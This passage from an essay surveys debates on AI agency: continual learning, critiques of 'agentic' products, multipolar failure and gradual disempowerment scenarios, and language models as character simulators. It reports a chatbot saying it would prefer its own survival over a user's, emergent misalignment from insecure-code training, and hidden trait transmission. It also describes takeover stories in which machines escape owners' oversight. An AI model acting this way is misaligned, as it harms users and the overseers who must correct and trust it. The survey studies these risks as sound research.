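Some reinforcement learning researchers make a similar complaint about their own field. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, want it to treat learning as adaptation rather than as the search for a solution. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that if a problem calls for endless learning, no fixed policy can be optimal, because finding it would end the learning. They also drop the assumption that an agent can return to an earlier state, pointing out that a reader can never return to the state they were in before reading the paper's words.

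In their replacement, a learning rule σ takes the whole history h of actions and observations and selects the policy to use next:

πₙ = σ(hₙ)

The policy can now change at every step, but the learning rule that updates it is still fixed.

Bowling and Elelimy have no optimal policy to measure an agent against, so they compare it with a list of alternative policies. For each situation the agent reached, they ask how much more reward it would have collected from there by switching to an alternative. The agent counts as well adapted if the average shortfall goes to zero for every alternative on the list. They concede that this standard can't rank two agents, because each meets different situations.

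It is also a poor guide to influence, because an agent can be perfectly adapted to a world that it has changed to fit its policy. In the invented recommender, policies A and B treat narrow users alike, so once B has made its users narrow, its average shortfall against A goes to zero.

Some deployed systems already use continual learning. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe the usual practice as "train-then-fix", in which developers freeze a policy, release it, and retrain it when it gets worse. They accept that this is fine for a checkers program that has solved the game. Their main counterexample is Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers learn from which suggestions people accept, and releasing a model and collecting data for the next takes one and a half to two hours. The system came to show 21%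 fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The ride-hailing company Lyft has let its matching system update itself since 2021, which brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue. Its engineers admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

These cases support Flint's point about the handover. Cursor Tab's developers hand over a little influence every couple of hours and can take it back in the next release. The downside is that a model tested for safety in the morning may be replaced by the afternoon. Still, according to Behdin and colleagues, most providers of large language models release a new model only every few months, so the old assumption often holds for the weights themselves.

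The fixed-policy criticism has become more pressing for systems with lasting memory, even where nobody changes the weights. Foster lists persistence, the accumulation of "state, context, and experience", as one of four properties of agentic systems. In the experiment described in *Memphis* (2026), the language model GPT-6.1 Sol simulates the workers, shops, client and traffic that an AI agent has to deal with. Every call to the model starts a new session, and its only memory is its notes. The model's own policy is fixed, but if we count the notes as part of the system, the system rewrites part of its policy on every call. That view makes it obvious that changing the notes is a way to change later behaviour, which someone who tested only the model, with no notes, could miss.

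### Two verdicts on "agentic" products

By 2025 companies were calling many products "agentic", and two critiques of the label came to nearly opposite conclusions. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (Gardner and Baulin, 2025) uses "agentic" for systems that give an impression of autonomy and reserves "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which so far means living things. Hamidi and Deacon also look to biology in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), where they try to ground agency in theories of the origin of life.

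Gardner and Baulin call the agency of a language-model product a "facade" over operations on large arrays of numbers. In their view, words like "belief" and "planning" add no mathematical detail. They think the idea of an agent borrows too much from how humans see themselves, including the habit of dividing the world into objects with borders. They would rather study materials whose physical properties do some of the computing, or whole systems in which local interactions produce complicated behaviour, such as ant colonies and swarms of simple robots.

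Gardner and Baulin's point about arrays of numbers proves less than they suggest. Dennett's chess player in the Game of Life was only cells switching on and off, yet treating it as a chess player still worked best. It also matters little that a language model's goals come from its prompt, because those goals can still guide its behaviour when circumstances change. Gardner and Baulin make a stronger point when they warn that calling a machine an agent can blur who is responsible for what it does. They also acknowledge that systems without defined roles, their proposed alternative, may be harder to evaluate, explain and control, and they caution against abandoning agent-based designs before anyone has thoroughly tested a replacement.

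Xing, Deng and Hou (2026), in *Critique of Agent Model*, also deny that today's products are real agents, but they want to build real ones. They compare systems on goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning, which come from engineered scaffolding around the model in an "agentic" system but arise within an "agentive" one. Introducing the paper online, Deng wrote that better agents come from "models that can harness themselves". The proposed design breaks large goals into smaller ones, has an identity that evolves, and tries out actions in a separately trained model of the world. A passage quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) describes its learning as "continuous and endogenous", meaning that the system updates its own parameters after deployment, from both actual and imagined experience.

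Such a machine would violate the fixed-policy assumption by design. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't track danger very closely. The drug-discovery loop was goal-directed, yet by this standard it would be merely agentic because engineers had assembled it from separate services. Where the parts are located matters more for control. People can open a folder of notes, read it and delete a line. They would have a much harder time finding the same information if it were spread across a network's weights and the network were revising those weights itself. Xing and colleagues intend agentive systems to remain under human oversight, but moving memory and goals inside the model would make that oversight harder.

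## Harm from processes that no single agent directs (2021 to 2025)

A few weeks before Flint's two essays appeared, the AI researcher Andrew Critch criticized the agent model for a different reason. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction, but no person, company or machine is the main cause. A "multipolar" world has many powerful parties instead of one. Critch was willing to call the machines in these stories agents, but he thought that anyone who studied them one at a time would miss the reason for the outcome.

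### The production web

The main story goes like this:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning, and competing companies use it to build software that advises managers.
2. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly. Companies that hold back fall behind, so it spreads to nearly every industry.
3. Mostly automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities start trading with each other. Together with robotic factories that can build almost anything, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside companies.
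4. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, most of the web's human workers have left with generous retirement packages.
5. Banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that consumers have suffered. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.
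6. People finally realize that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the facilities are well defended and everyone depends on them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

Critch then varied who does what, but all the versions end the same way. In a second version, automation replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. In a much faster version, automated trading organizations hand out free houses, cars and yachts, partly to keep homeowners from opposing them.

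Critch called this kind of process a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP. It involves many agents and tends to play out the same way regardless of which agents carry out which steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. Whoever is in front finds the way, so it is also agent-agnostic. It may be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to talk one person out of it. Critch suspected that, similarly, changing the conditions for all AI companies could be both easier and more effective than fixing or shutting down a single one.

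In his view, a RAAP persists because of some control loop. In the production web, the loop is competitive pressure, which favors faster producers and eliminates slower ones, including people. He advised against treating the process as an agent, which he thought would confuse more than it helped. Some RAAPs may also be good. He supported a proposal for market-like competition to find the best ways of regulating AI, because such a process might protect society.

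Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explained it in terms of roles. He thought a market's structure would explain its failure better than the choices of particular firms would, because if one firm gives up its role, another can take it over. That structure includes the relationship between producers and consumers, any monopolies or unions, and regulation. Gilbert believed the most likely route to disaster was a form of market failure that might call for new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms.

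### A market with two kinds of firm

A small invented market shows the mechanism. In some firms people review the software's decisions, while other firms have dropped review to save time. The unreviewed firms grow by 30% a year and the reviewed firms by 10%. The unreviewed firms start with 1% of the market, so after t years the ratio of their sales to everyone else's is:

r = (1 ÷ 99) × (1.3 ÷ 1.1)ᵗ

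Their share of the market is r ÷ (1 + r). It reaches 5% after 10 years, 22% after 20, 50% after about 27.5, and 89% after 40.

The calculation doesn't depend on who runs the firms or what they want. If one owner restores review out of conscience and another sells up, the result hardly changes as long as some unreviewed firms remain and grow faster. It comes sooner if other firms copy them. In Flint's terms, the market is an optimizing system whose basin is any unreviewed share above zero and whose target is a market with almost no review. No firm needs to want that result, just as policy B spread through the recommender company without planning anything.

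The reviewed firms, however, are still growing by 10% a year, so they are almost 14 times their original size by the time they have lost half the market. Their falling share seriously harms people only if something else also happens. The unreviewed firms might use up a scarce resource such as farmland, gain power over the law, or stop passing their earnings on to their owners. None of this follows from the arithmetic.

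### The dispute over why the owners lose

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this problem in a long exchange with Critch. He argued that a firm that served its shareholders well would automate just as thoroughly, join the same trade network and produce just as efficiently, so competition explains why firms produce so much but not what happens to the proceeds. If food and oxygen were running out, he would expect a machine that served its owners to put as much effort into securing those supplies as other machines put into securing electricity. He therefore thought the story depended on machines not doing what their owners wanted, which is the ordinary alignment problem.

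Critch replied by describing a board of directors and its automated chief executive. At first they meet regularly, and the board corrects the machine's course. Then the board sees that the meetings slow the company down and tells the machine to act without them. The machine may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Each company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law. Throughout, the machine is obeying its board, which told it to go faster.

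He also preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and warned against rounding 0.9999 up to 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, not 1. This comparison assumes that small errors compound and that nobody corrects them. Regular meetings would correct them, so the comparison holds only once the boards have given up those meetings.

Christiano was not persuaded. For him, a machine that keeps its owner happy with each decision while drifting away from what the owner really wants is a central example of misalignment. Another participant suggested that the two men were picturing different meetings. If a small team can check the machine in a couple of days, it is only slightly misaligned at first, and competition causes most of the harm. If checking it takes a large part of the effort that went into training it, the machine was badly misaligned from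 the start. The suggestion is useful because a company could measure how much effort its checks take.

The two also disagreed about how much a competitor loses by keeping human values. Christiano imagined an economy where people save 99% of their income on average, but one person saves only 95%. He estimated that this person's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction saved, the share falls by only about 31%. In the invented market, by contrast, the reviewed firms hold only about 1.5% of the market by the time total sales have grown that much. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on whether human control slows a firm's growth slightly or eliminates most of it.

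Critch agreed that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run, but worried about the early years. A subculture devoted to efficiency might make one country more productive, and its rivals would then copy the subculture to keep up. The parts of each country devoted to production might also cooperate unusually well, because their shared aim was simple. Christiano asked for a concrete case. American firms that gave their methods to Chinese firms would lose out to American firms that didn't, so he couldn't see why the two industries would cooperate better than the two governments. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. That could happen, but self-interested firms already make such deals, and these deals don't explain how the firms would escape their owners' control.

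Carl Shulman doubted that governments would stand by. At the time, the United States produced over $20 trillion of a world economy of more than $130 trillion, and the AI industry was even more concentrated. He argued that a few governments could force a slowdown, and that honest AI advisers would warn leaders that they would die without a slowdown. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that humanity would die out this century through a race between cultures in which each gradually gives up control of its technology. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at no more than about 3%.

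In Critch's story of a "flash war", two countries threaten each other with automatic annihilation, and one country's detection system malfunctions. One participant tried to adapt the story so that it involved no disloyal machines. In the revised version, the AI advisers are loyal but bad at bargaining. They sincerely recommend hair-trigger threats, and their governments trust them because they are so good at other things. Shulman replied that systems powerful enough to be put in charge of such weapons should be able to forecast the danger. This is probably right for most systems, but a system can be excellent at one task and bad at another, so the example shows that loyalty isn't always enough.

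Rohin Shah thought the production web story depended on failures of both coordination and alignment, and would no longer be very plausible if either were much better. Critch agreed, and had compared the agent-focused and agent-agnostic accounts to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body. Shah still guessed that technical researchers would usually do more good by working on alignment. Christiano soon published his own story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), in which society handles AI more competently than he expected but the outcome is worse. He said that every machine in the story was misaligned.

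### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extended the argument from companies to whole societies. They start from the claim that economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need human labour and thought. This second reason is easy to overlook because institutions have always needed people. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, people lose the influence that comes from being needed, and their votes and purchases also have less influence.

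In the economy, AI replaces workers and then the people who make economic decisions. In culture, it produces more and more of what people read and watch and provides some of their companionship, so the ideas that spread may be those that exploit human weaknesses. The state can tax AI profits instead of wages, which gives it less reason to represent its citizens. If wage taxes supplied 80% of a government's revenue, a general strike would cut off most of its income, so the government would have to listen. If they supplied only 8%, the same strike would cost it a tenth as much, even though everyone could still vote.

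These changes can reinforce each other. Companies that grow rich through automation can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which lets them automate further. None of this requires an AI to seek power or AIs to plot together. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become permanent and even lead to extinction, and say no one has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

The paper offers a partial answer to Christiano's question about the owners. One of its coauthors pointed out that companies, states and other self-preserving structures, rather than individuals, develop and deploy most AI. An AI that serves such a structure faithfully may not serve people, because the structure is less aligned with them than it seems.

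In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one critic thought the same pressures would more probably concentrate power among a few people. The critic assumed that developers can prevent their AI from telling blatant lies, that no powerful society gives AI strong property rights before people have good reason to trust it, and that there is no global war. Shareholders would then still collect their profits and could change what the machines do. A coauthor replied that shareholders already know little about what their companies do, and that a chief executive who notices a harmful practice can end it at one company but not at its competitors. This explains how harm could continue, but not how shareholders would lose, since they can collect dividends without knowing much about their companies. The critic had asked for a plausible story in which shareholders, taxpayers and corrupt politicians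 all lose, and largely did not get one.

Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly agrees with the paper, thinks it relies on an unstated assumption. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), he predicts that people will increasingly set up AI systems to run without any owner's direct control, because those who insist on control will lose to those who don't. He thinks the economist Tyler Cowen misread the paper by supposing that humans would own and control every AI. Mowshowitz's prediction would supply what the argument about shareholders is missing, but it is also the claim that most needs evidence, because an owner can let a machine act without approval and still keep the right to its earnings.

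Other critics repeated Christiano's point that people with loyal AI advisers would foresee problems and ask how to avoid them. In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a coauthor replied with the example of small states in an arms race, each with highly capable AI diplomats. The diplomats might end the race, or they might race to make irrevocable threats, while the states with weaker diplomats refuse any complicated deal for fear of a trick. The coauthor sees the main question as whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. Experiments with groups of AI negotiators could begin to answer it.

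Another commenter proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", by which an AI that satisfies the preferences of unwise people will not supply the wisdom they lack. Someone may prefer not to rock the boat or question a cherished belief, and a faithful assistant could respect that preference until the person is harmed. If so, Christiano can't infer from an owner's ruin that the AI failed to serve the owner's preferences. Designers could make an AI favour the preferences people would hold after reflection, but that means deliberately changing people's minds, which gives the designers considerable power.

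Jedlička (2026) argues more broadly, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse, and so describe a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People respond to what they expect, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail all withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The invented market leaves out such reactions. If voters become alarmed when the unreviewed firms reach a 20% share, in about year 19, and pass a law that removes those firms' growth advantage, the share stays at 20%.

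This is a serious objection to any forecast made by extending a curve. But Jedlička also sees a risk in public reaction. He uses "social singularity" to mean an abrupt break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, and he thinks this expectation, as well as the technology itself, may cause some of the most serious disruption.

### Two calmer descriptions

An analysis of AI at the level of society need not predict catastrophe. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Each lets people use information that others have accumulated, usually by compressing it. A price, for example, sums up enough about mines and shipping routes to guide a buyer who knows nothing about either. A language model similarly compresses an enormous body of text, which people can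 then rearrange in new ways. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

On this view, the familiar chatbot character is an invented figure, like Hercules or Peter Rabbit, that makes information easier to absorb. Farrell and colleagues want researchers to ask who gains from the technology and what it does to culture. Models are most accurate about what is common in their training data, so they may make culture more uniform. The companies that own them may also profit at the expense of the people whose writing they use. Summaries can also be dangerous without containing any goal. Before 2008, for example, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building.

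Farrell and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that larger models won't become agents because they "simply sample and generate text and images". That describes a model on its own, but companies now run such models in loops with tools and memory, and the resulting systems can carry out long tasks. In the 2025 article, Farrell and colleagues accept that future AI might be more like an intelligent agent. But in a follow-up, *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Cosma Shalizi still call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They may be right about motivation, but a system can keep pursuing a goal it was given, and a company that uses it has to plan for that.

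Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similarly calm conclusion for different reasons. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organizations to adopt those products. Adoption is slow, especially where mistakes have serious consequences, so they expect people to have time to adapt and to keep control. In *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), Farrell describes how debate came to center on this essay and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. Later that year the two camps published a list of points they agreed on, including that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

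Narayanan and Kapoor would mainly dispute the growth rates in the invented market, as would a reader of Critch's essay who objected that large companies can stay inefficient for years and that customers may resist automation. If unreviewed firms grew by 15% a year instead of 30%, they would need about 103 years to take half the market. The process would be the same, but several generations of voters and lawmakers would have time to respond. To judge which growth rate is realistic, one would have to know both how quickly AI can do a task and how quickly hospitals, banks and courts will let it do the task without supervision.

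### Changing the rules or changing the machines

A process-level description is most useful to people who can change the conditions everyone works under. The table compares some changes to the invented market.

| Change | When unreviewed firms hold half the market |
|---|---|
| None | Year 27 to 28 |
| New owners take over all the unreviewed firms but keep their methods | Year 27 to 28 |
| In year 20, half of the unreviewed firms, by sales, restore review | Year 32 to 33 |
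| From the start, liability for mistakes cuts unreviewed growth to 15% | After about 103 years |
| From the start, liability for mistakes cuts unreviewed growth to 10% | Never |

Persuading half of the offending firms to reform takes great effort and gains about five years. Making mistakes more expensive for everyone does far more, and nobody has to inspect the software. Critch therefore wanted to reduce competitive pressure and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other, as well as give each AI better preferences. Farrell and colleagues point to libel law, peer review and deposit insurance as institutions that limited the harm from earlier technologies. People had to work hard to create these institutions and had to revise them constantly.

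The table assumes that the liability rule covers the whole market, but in Critch's third story companies escape it by moving to countries with looser rules. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenues, requiring human oversight of important decisions and limiting what AI systems may own. Mowshowitz doubts that competing countries would enforce such measures. He also questions the value of an overseer who doesn't understand the decisions and expects to lose the job for slowing things down. Requiring an overseer's signature by law is much easier than ensuring that the overseer has the time and confidence to refuse.

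Process-level descriptions are also of little use for predicting what a particular system will do next. The invented market treats all unreviewed firms alike. One firm might pay its profits to its shareholders every quarter while the software running another quietly moves money out of its shareholders' reach, but if both firms grow at the same rate, the calculation gives the same result for each. A manager deciding whether to give one of these systems access to the company's bank account needs to know how it behaves when a payment fails and nobody is watching, which the industry's growth rate doesn't show.

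## Language models as simulators of characters (2022 to 2026)

The software that a manager might now trust with a company's bank account usually contains a language model. On its own, such a model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. In symbols, it computes

P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₙ),

where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens so far.

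A short program turns these probabilities into text. It draws one token at random in proportion to its probability, adds it to the end, feeds the longer text back into the model and repeats. Suppose the text so far is "The payment failed, so the assistant", and the model gives "retried" a probability of 0.5, "told" 0.3 and "hid" 0.01. The program will usually draw one of the first two. If it draws "hid", the model then calculates what is likely to come next in a text about an assistant that hides things.

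*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains how two more steps turn this loop into a chatbot. First, a developer writes an opening, hidden from the user, that describes a helpful AI and gives some sample dialogue. The program then alternates between the user's messages and the model's continuations. The most likely continuation is what a character fitting that description would say. So "the AI" could mean either the network that computes the probabilities or the character that appears in the text.

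### A law of physics and the things that obey it

In September 2022, a researcher writing as janus published "Simulators", an essay based on this distinction. It calls the model the simulator and the things that appear in its text simulacra. Janus compared the model to a law of physics, which applies equally to every situation, and the simulacra to the things that obey the law. Some simulacra are people with plans, and others are rocks or weather. On this view, some of the simulacra are agents, but the simulator is not. In the Game of Life, the simulator would be the rule that switches cells on and off, and Dennett's chess player would be a simulacrum.

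Janus thought people mistook one prompt's poor answer for the limit of what GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could do. Similarly, a student who fails an exam doesn't show the limit of what the laws of physics allow, since another student who obeys the same laws may pass.

Janus quoted Flint's warning that the agent model makes the range of possible machines look narrower than it is, and then considered whether familiar labels such as "oracle" and "tool" fit GPT-3. An oracle is supposed to give true answers, but a model trained on human writing gives realistic answers, which can be wrong because people often are. Given a question, GPT-3 may also continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. A tool is built for a particular task, whereas nobody had trained GPT-3 specifically for most of the tasks people gave it.

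The label "agent" took longer to reject, because one can always describe the model as an agent that only wants to predict text. Such an agent should try to make its future text easier to predict, and should resist being switched off. But in pre-training, the first stage of training, the model's guesses have no such consequences. The sentence "The answer is a question" provides four exercises: predict "answer" after "The", "is" after "The answer", and so on. The training program adjusts the network according to its guesses, but no guess changes the next exercise. The model therefore has no opportunity to do what Policy B did in the invented recommender's ten-day test, which it won by changing the users.

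This is a good argument about pre-training, but it doesn't cover later training in which developers score whole answers or completed tasks. An early token can then earn reward through its effect on later ones, and janus left open how much this would affect the argument. The comparison with physics is also only partly reassuring. As janus pointed out, a good enough predictor can simulate agents with any goals, so a neutral simulator can still produce a dangerous character.

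### Role play

Shanahan and colleagues wanted a way to use everyday words such as "believes" and "wants" about a chatbot without taking them literally. They suggested that a chatbot plays a role, more like an improvising actor than one who has studied a part.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrated this with the game of 20 questions. Unlike a human player, a chatbot that says "I've thought of an object" may not have chosen one, and may only be giving answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up and asks for the object, then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers. They think the same is true of the chatbot's character. At any moment many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new sentence rules some out.

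This account also separates three kinds of false statement that look alike on the page:

- A chatbot that is making things up will give very different answers when someone generates the reply several times.
- One that plays an honest character with outdated information will keep giving the same wrong answer. A model whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup final will say that France are the champions.
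- One that plays a deceiver may also be consistent, but its story will depend on the listener. A crooked car dealer lies about the car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. A tester can catch the dealer by playing both buyers.

These are useful tests because they don't require anyone to settle whether the model "really" believes anything.

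In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Shanahan and colleagues explained that the internet is full of characters who want to live, including AI characters who turn on people, so a model may well continue a threatening conversation as one of them would. They did not think this made such behaviour safe, because if a chatbot can send email or move money, the victim of a role-played theft loses real money. It is also unclear what such a character would try to protect. It might be the servers, the program serving all users, or just the present conversation.

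Shanahan and colleagues noted that a chatbot playing 20 questions could write down an object in a hidden note before the first question, which would fix the object for the whole game. Many current systems keep such notes, so their roles may be more settled than those of a model without them. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models that had only been pre-trained, and warned that further training might blur the line between simulator and character.

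By 2026, many people thought that the improviser picture understated how stable the characters had become, a change that Beckmann and Butlin (2026) trace in *Where is the Mind?*. They also dispute that only the transcript connects one token to the next. In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers and 8 channels per layer that carry information from earlier tokens, predicting what follows the 101st token draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier computations. If a chatbot has anything like a mind, they think it most likely belongs to the model running in a single conversation, a persona within that conversation, or a persona that recurs across many conversations. The choice matters for anyone who wants to hold an AI system responsible for something or protect it.

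### The persona selection model

The most detailed version of the newer view comes from three researchers at the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*. They use "the Assistant" for the character whose lines a chatbot generates, as distinct from the network that generates them. Their account has four parts:

1. In pre-training, a model learns to simulate a great many personas, with some probability for each.
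2. Post-training, in which developers reward good answers and discourage bad ones, provides evidence about which persona the Assistant is.
3. The result is a revised set of probabilities, which the conversation itself can shift further.
4. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished product behaves, so the way to predict it is to ask what the Assistant would do.

The second part works like Bayes' rule. Suppose a model starts with three hypotheses about the Assistant, and a developer then trains it on one example in which the Assistant slips unsafe code into a program without being asked. The numbers here are invented.

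| Persona | Probability before | Chance of writing the unsafe code | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.24 |
| Careless | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.43 |
| Malicious | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.012 | 0.32 |

The products add up to 0.037, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. A single example makes the malicious persona sixteen times as likely as before. After a second example, the probabilities are about 0.01, 0.31 and 0.69. A malicious character would also behave badly in conversations that have nothing to do with code, so this kind of training should make the model behave badly there too.

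Researchers had already found this effect, which they call emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to coding. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. When the newer GPT-4.1 was trained the same way, the figure was about 50%.

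Their control experiments are more informative than these rates. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training a model to stop refusing harmful requests. In the most telling control, the model was trained on the same insecure code, but the user in the training examples had asked for it, say for a class on security. This did not produce the effect either. The table gives the same result. If all three personas would write unsafe code on request with a probability of 0.9, every product is multiplied by 0.9 and the probabilities don't change. Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a model that had only been pre-trained before the insecure-code training, which fits the idea that the bad characters were there from the start.

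However, the arithmetic predicts the direction of the change much better than its size. It would put the probability of the malicious persona above 99.9% after ten examples, yet GPT-4o still answered most questions normally after 6,000. Part of the gap may be because a malicious character doesn't show its malice in every reply.

In the online discussion of the persona selection model, one commenter argued that the theory could also have explained the opposite result. Most people who write insecure code are badly trained, not evil, so if the language model had stayed friendly, someone could have counted that as a success for the theory too. One of the researchers replied that the flaws in this data look deliberate, and that what matters is whether malice became more common. He also cited a clearer case, in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds began answering other questions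 as if it were living in the 19th century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states. The commenter admitted that this was harder to explain away. The commenter is still right that predictions would be stronger evidence than explanations of known results.

Another experiment fits the theory less well. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could become misaligned too. It is hard to see what a reader could infer from the remaining numbers about the character who wrote them. Training can evidently pass on a trait in some way other than the one in the table.

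### Evidence from behaviour and from inside the network

If the Assistant comes from a stock of mostly human characters, it should sometimes speak as if it were human. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model that ran a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When the researchers began a Claude model's private reasoning with words about a secret goal, it completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Making paperclips is the standard goal of a dangerous AI in thought experiments, and post-training would not plausibly have rewarded that answer.

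Language models also make mistakes that few people would, such as saying 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues compare this to a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water and so gives a clever character a foolish line. The comparison is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any inhuman behaviour can be attributed to the model writing the character badly. The theory more reliably predicts what the Assistant will try to do than whether it will succeed.

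Some evidence comes from inside the network, where researchers can identify directions in its activity that correspond to particular concepts, and can strengthen or weaken them. In versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment, one group found a "toxic persona" direction that is also active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this direction increased the bad behaviour, and weakening it reduced the behaviour. Another group found an "Assistant axis", present even before post-training, with the Assistant near one end, close to helpful professionals. Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may overestimate how much of a network is reused, because the reused parts may be easier to interpret.

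The Assistant also seems to have a special status among a model's characters. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) tested how often a model, answering as the Assistant, claims to have written texts that it produced as other personas. The further a persona was from the Assistant in the network's internal activity, the less often the model claimed that persona's texts (correlation −0.88). The pattern did not hold when the model answered as other personas. A model that appears to recognize itself may therefore be recognizing the Assistant.

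This description suggests some unusual ways for developers to control a model. A company that wants its chatbot to keep certain instructions secret could train it to say either that it has none or that it can't discuss them. The first answer is a lie, so by this theory, training the model to give it teaches the model that the Assistant is a liar. Developers can also add stories about admirable AI systems to the training data. In one experiment, adding more descriptions of good AI behaviour during pre-training made the resulting assistants behave better, and adding more descriptions of bad behaviour made them behave worse. The Scientist AI proposal of 2025 would avoid characters altogether by training a model to treat text as evidence about the world rather than as something to imitate.

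### What might lie behind the Assistant

All of this is most useful if the Assistant is the only source of goals in the system. Marks and colleagues don't claim to know whether it is, and they describe several possibilities.

| View | What lies behind the Assistant | Would understanding the Assistant be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden agent | Something alien that plays the Assistant for its own reasons | No, because it could drop the act |
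| Router | A simple learned mechanism that chooses which persona to show | Not for predicting that choice |
| Actor | Another human-like persona playing the part | Only if the actor never distorts the part |
| Narrative | A story heading somewhere, with the Assistant as a character in it | No, because the story could be about its corruption |
| Neutral engine | A simulation with no goals of its own | Yes, apart from errors in the simulation |

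People often call the hidden agent a "shoggoth", after a tentacled monster in horror fiction, and draw it wearing a smiling mask. Marks and colleagues call the neutral-engine view the "operating system" view.

They ran an experiment that bears on these views. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in the user's voice, not the Assistant's. In it, the user offered two tasks and said that a coin flip would decide between them. Heads meant working out the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The text stopped just as the user was about to report the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

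To check that this wasn't a quirk of one prompt, the researchers paired each of five tasks the model likes with each of five it dislikes. They made two versions of each pair, one with the liked task on heads and one with it on tails, for 50 versions in total. The model systematically favoured the outcome that led to the task it liked. The version that had only been pre-trained gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

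So post-training changed more than the Assistant's own lines, and the model can't be purely predicting the coin flips that people report. Each view can still explain this result. The hidden agent may share the Assistant's tastes, things may go the Assistant's way in the story, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the engine writes. Other evidence counts against a powerful hidden agent. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and filled in the rest of the file, which presumably wouldn't have served the plans of a hidden agent.

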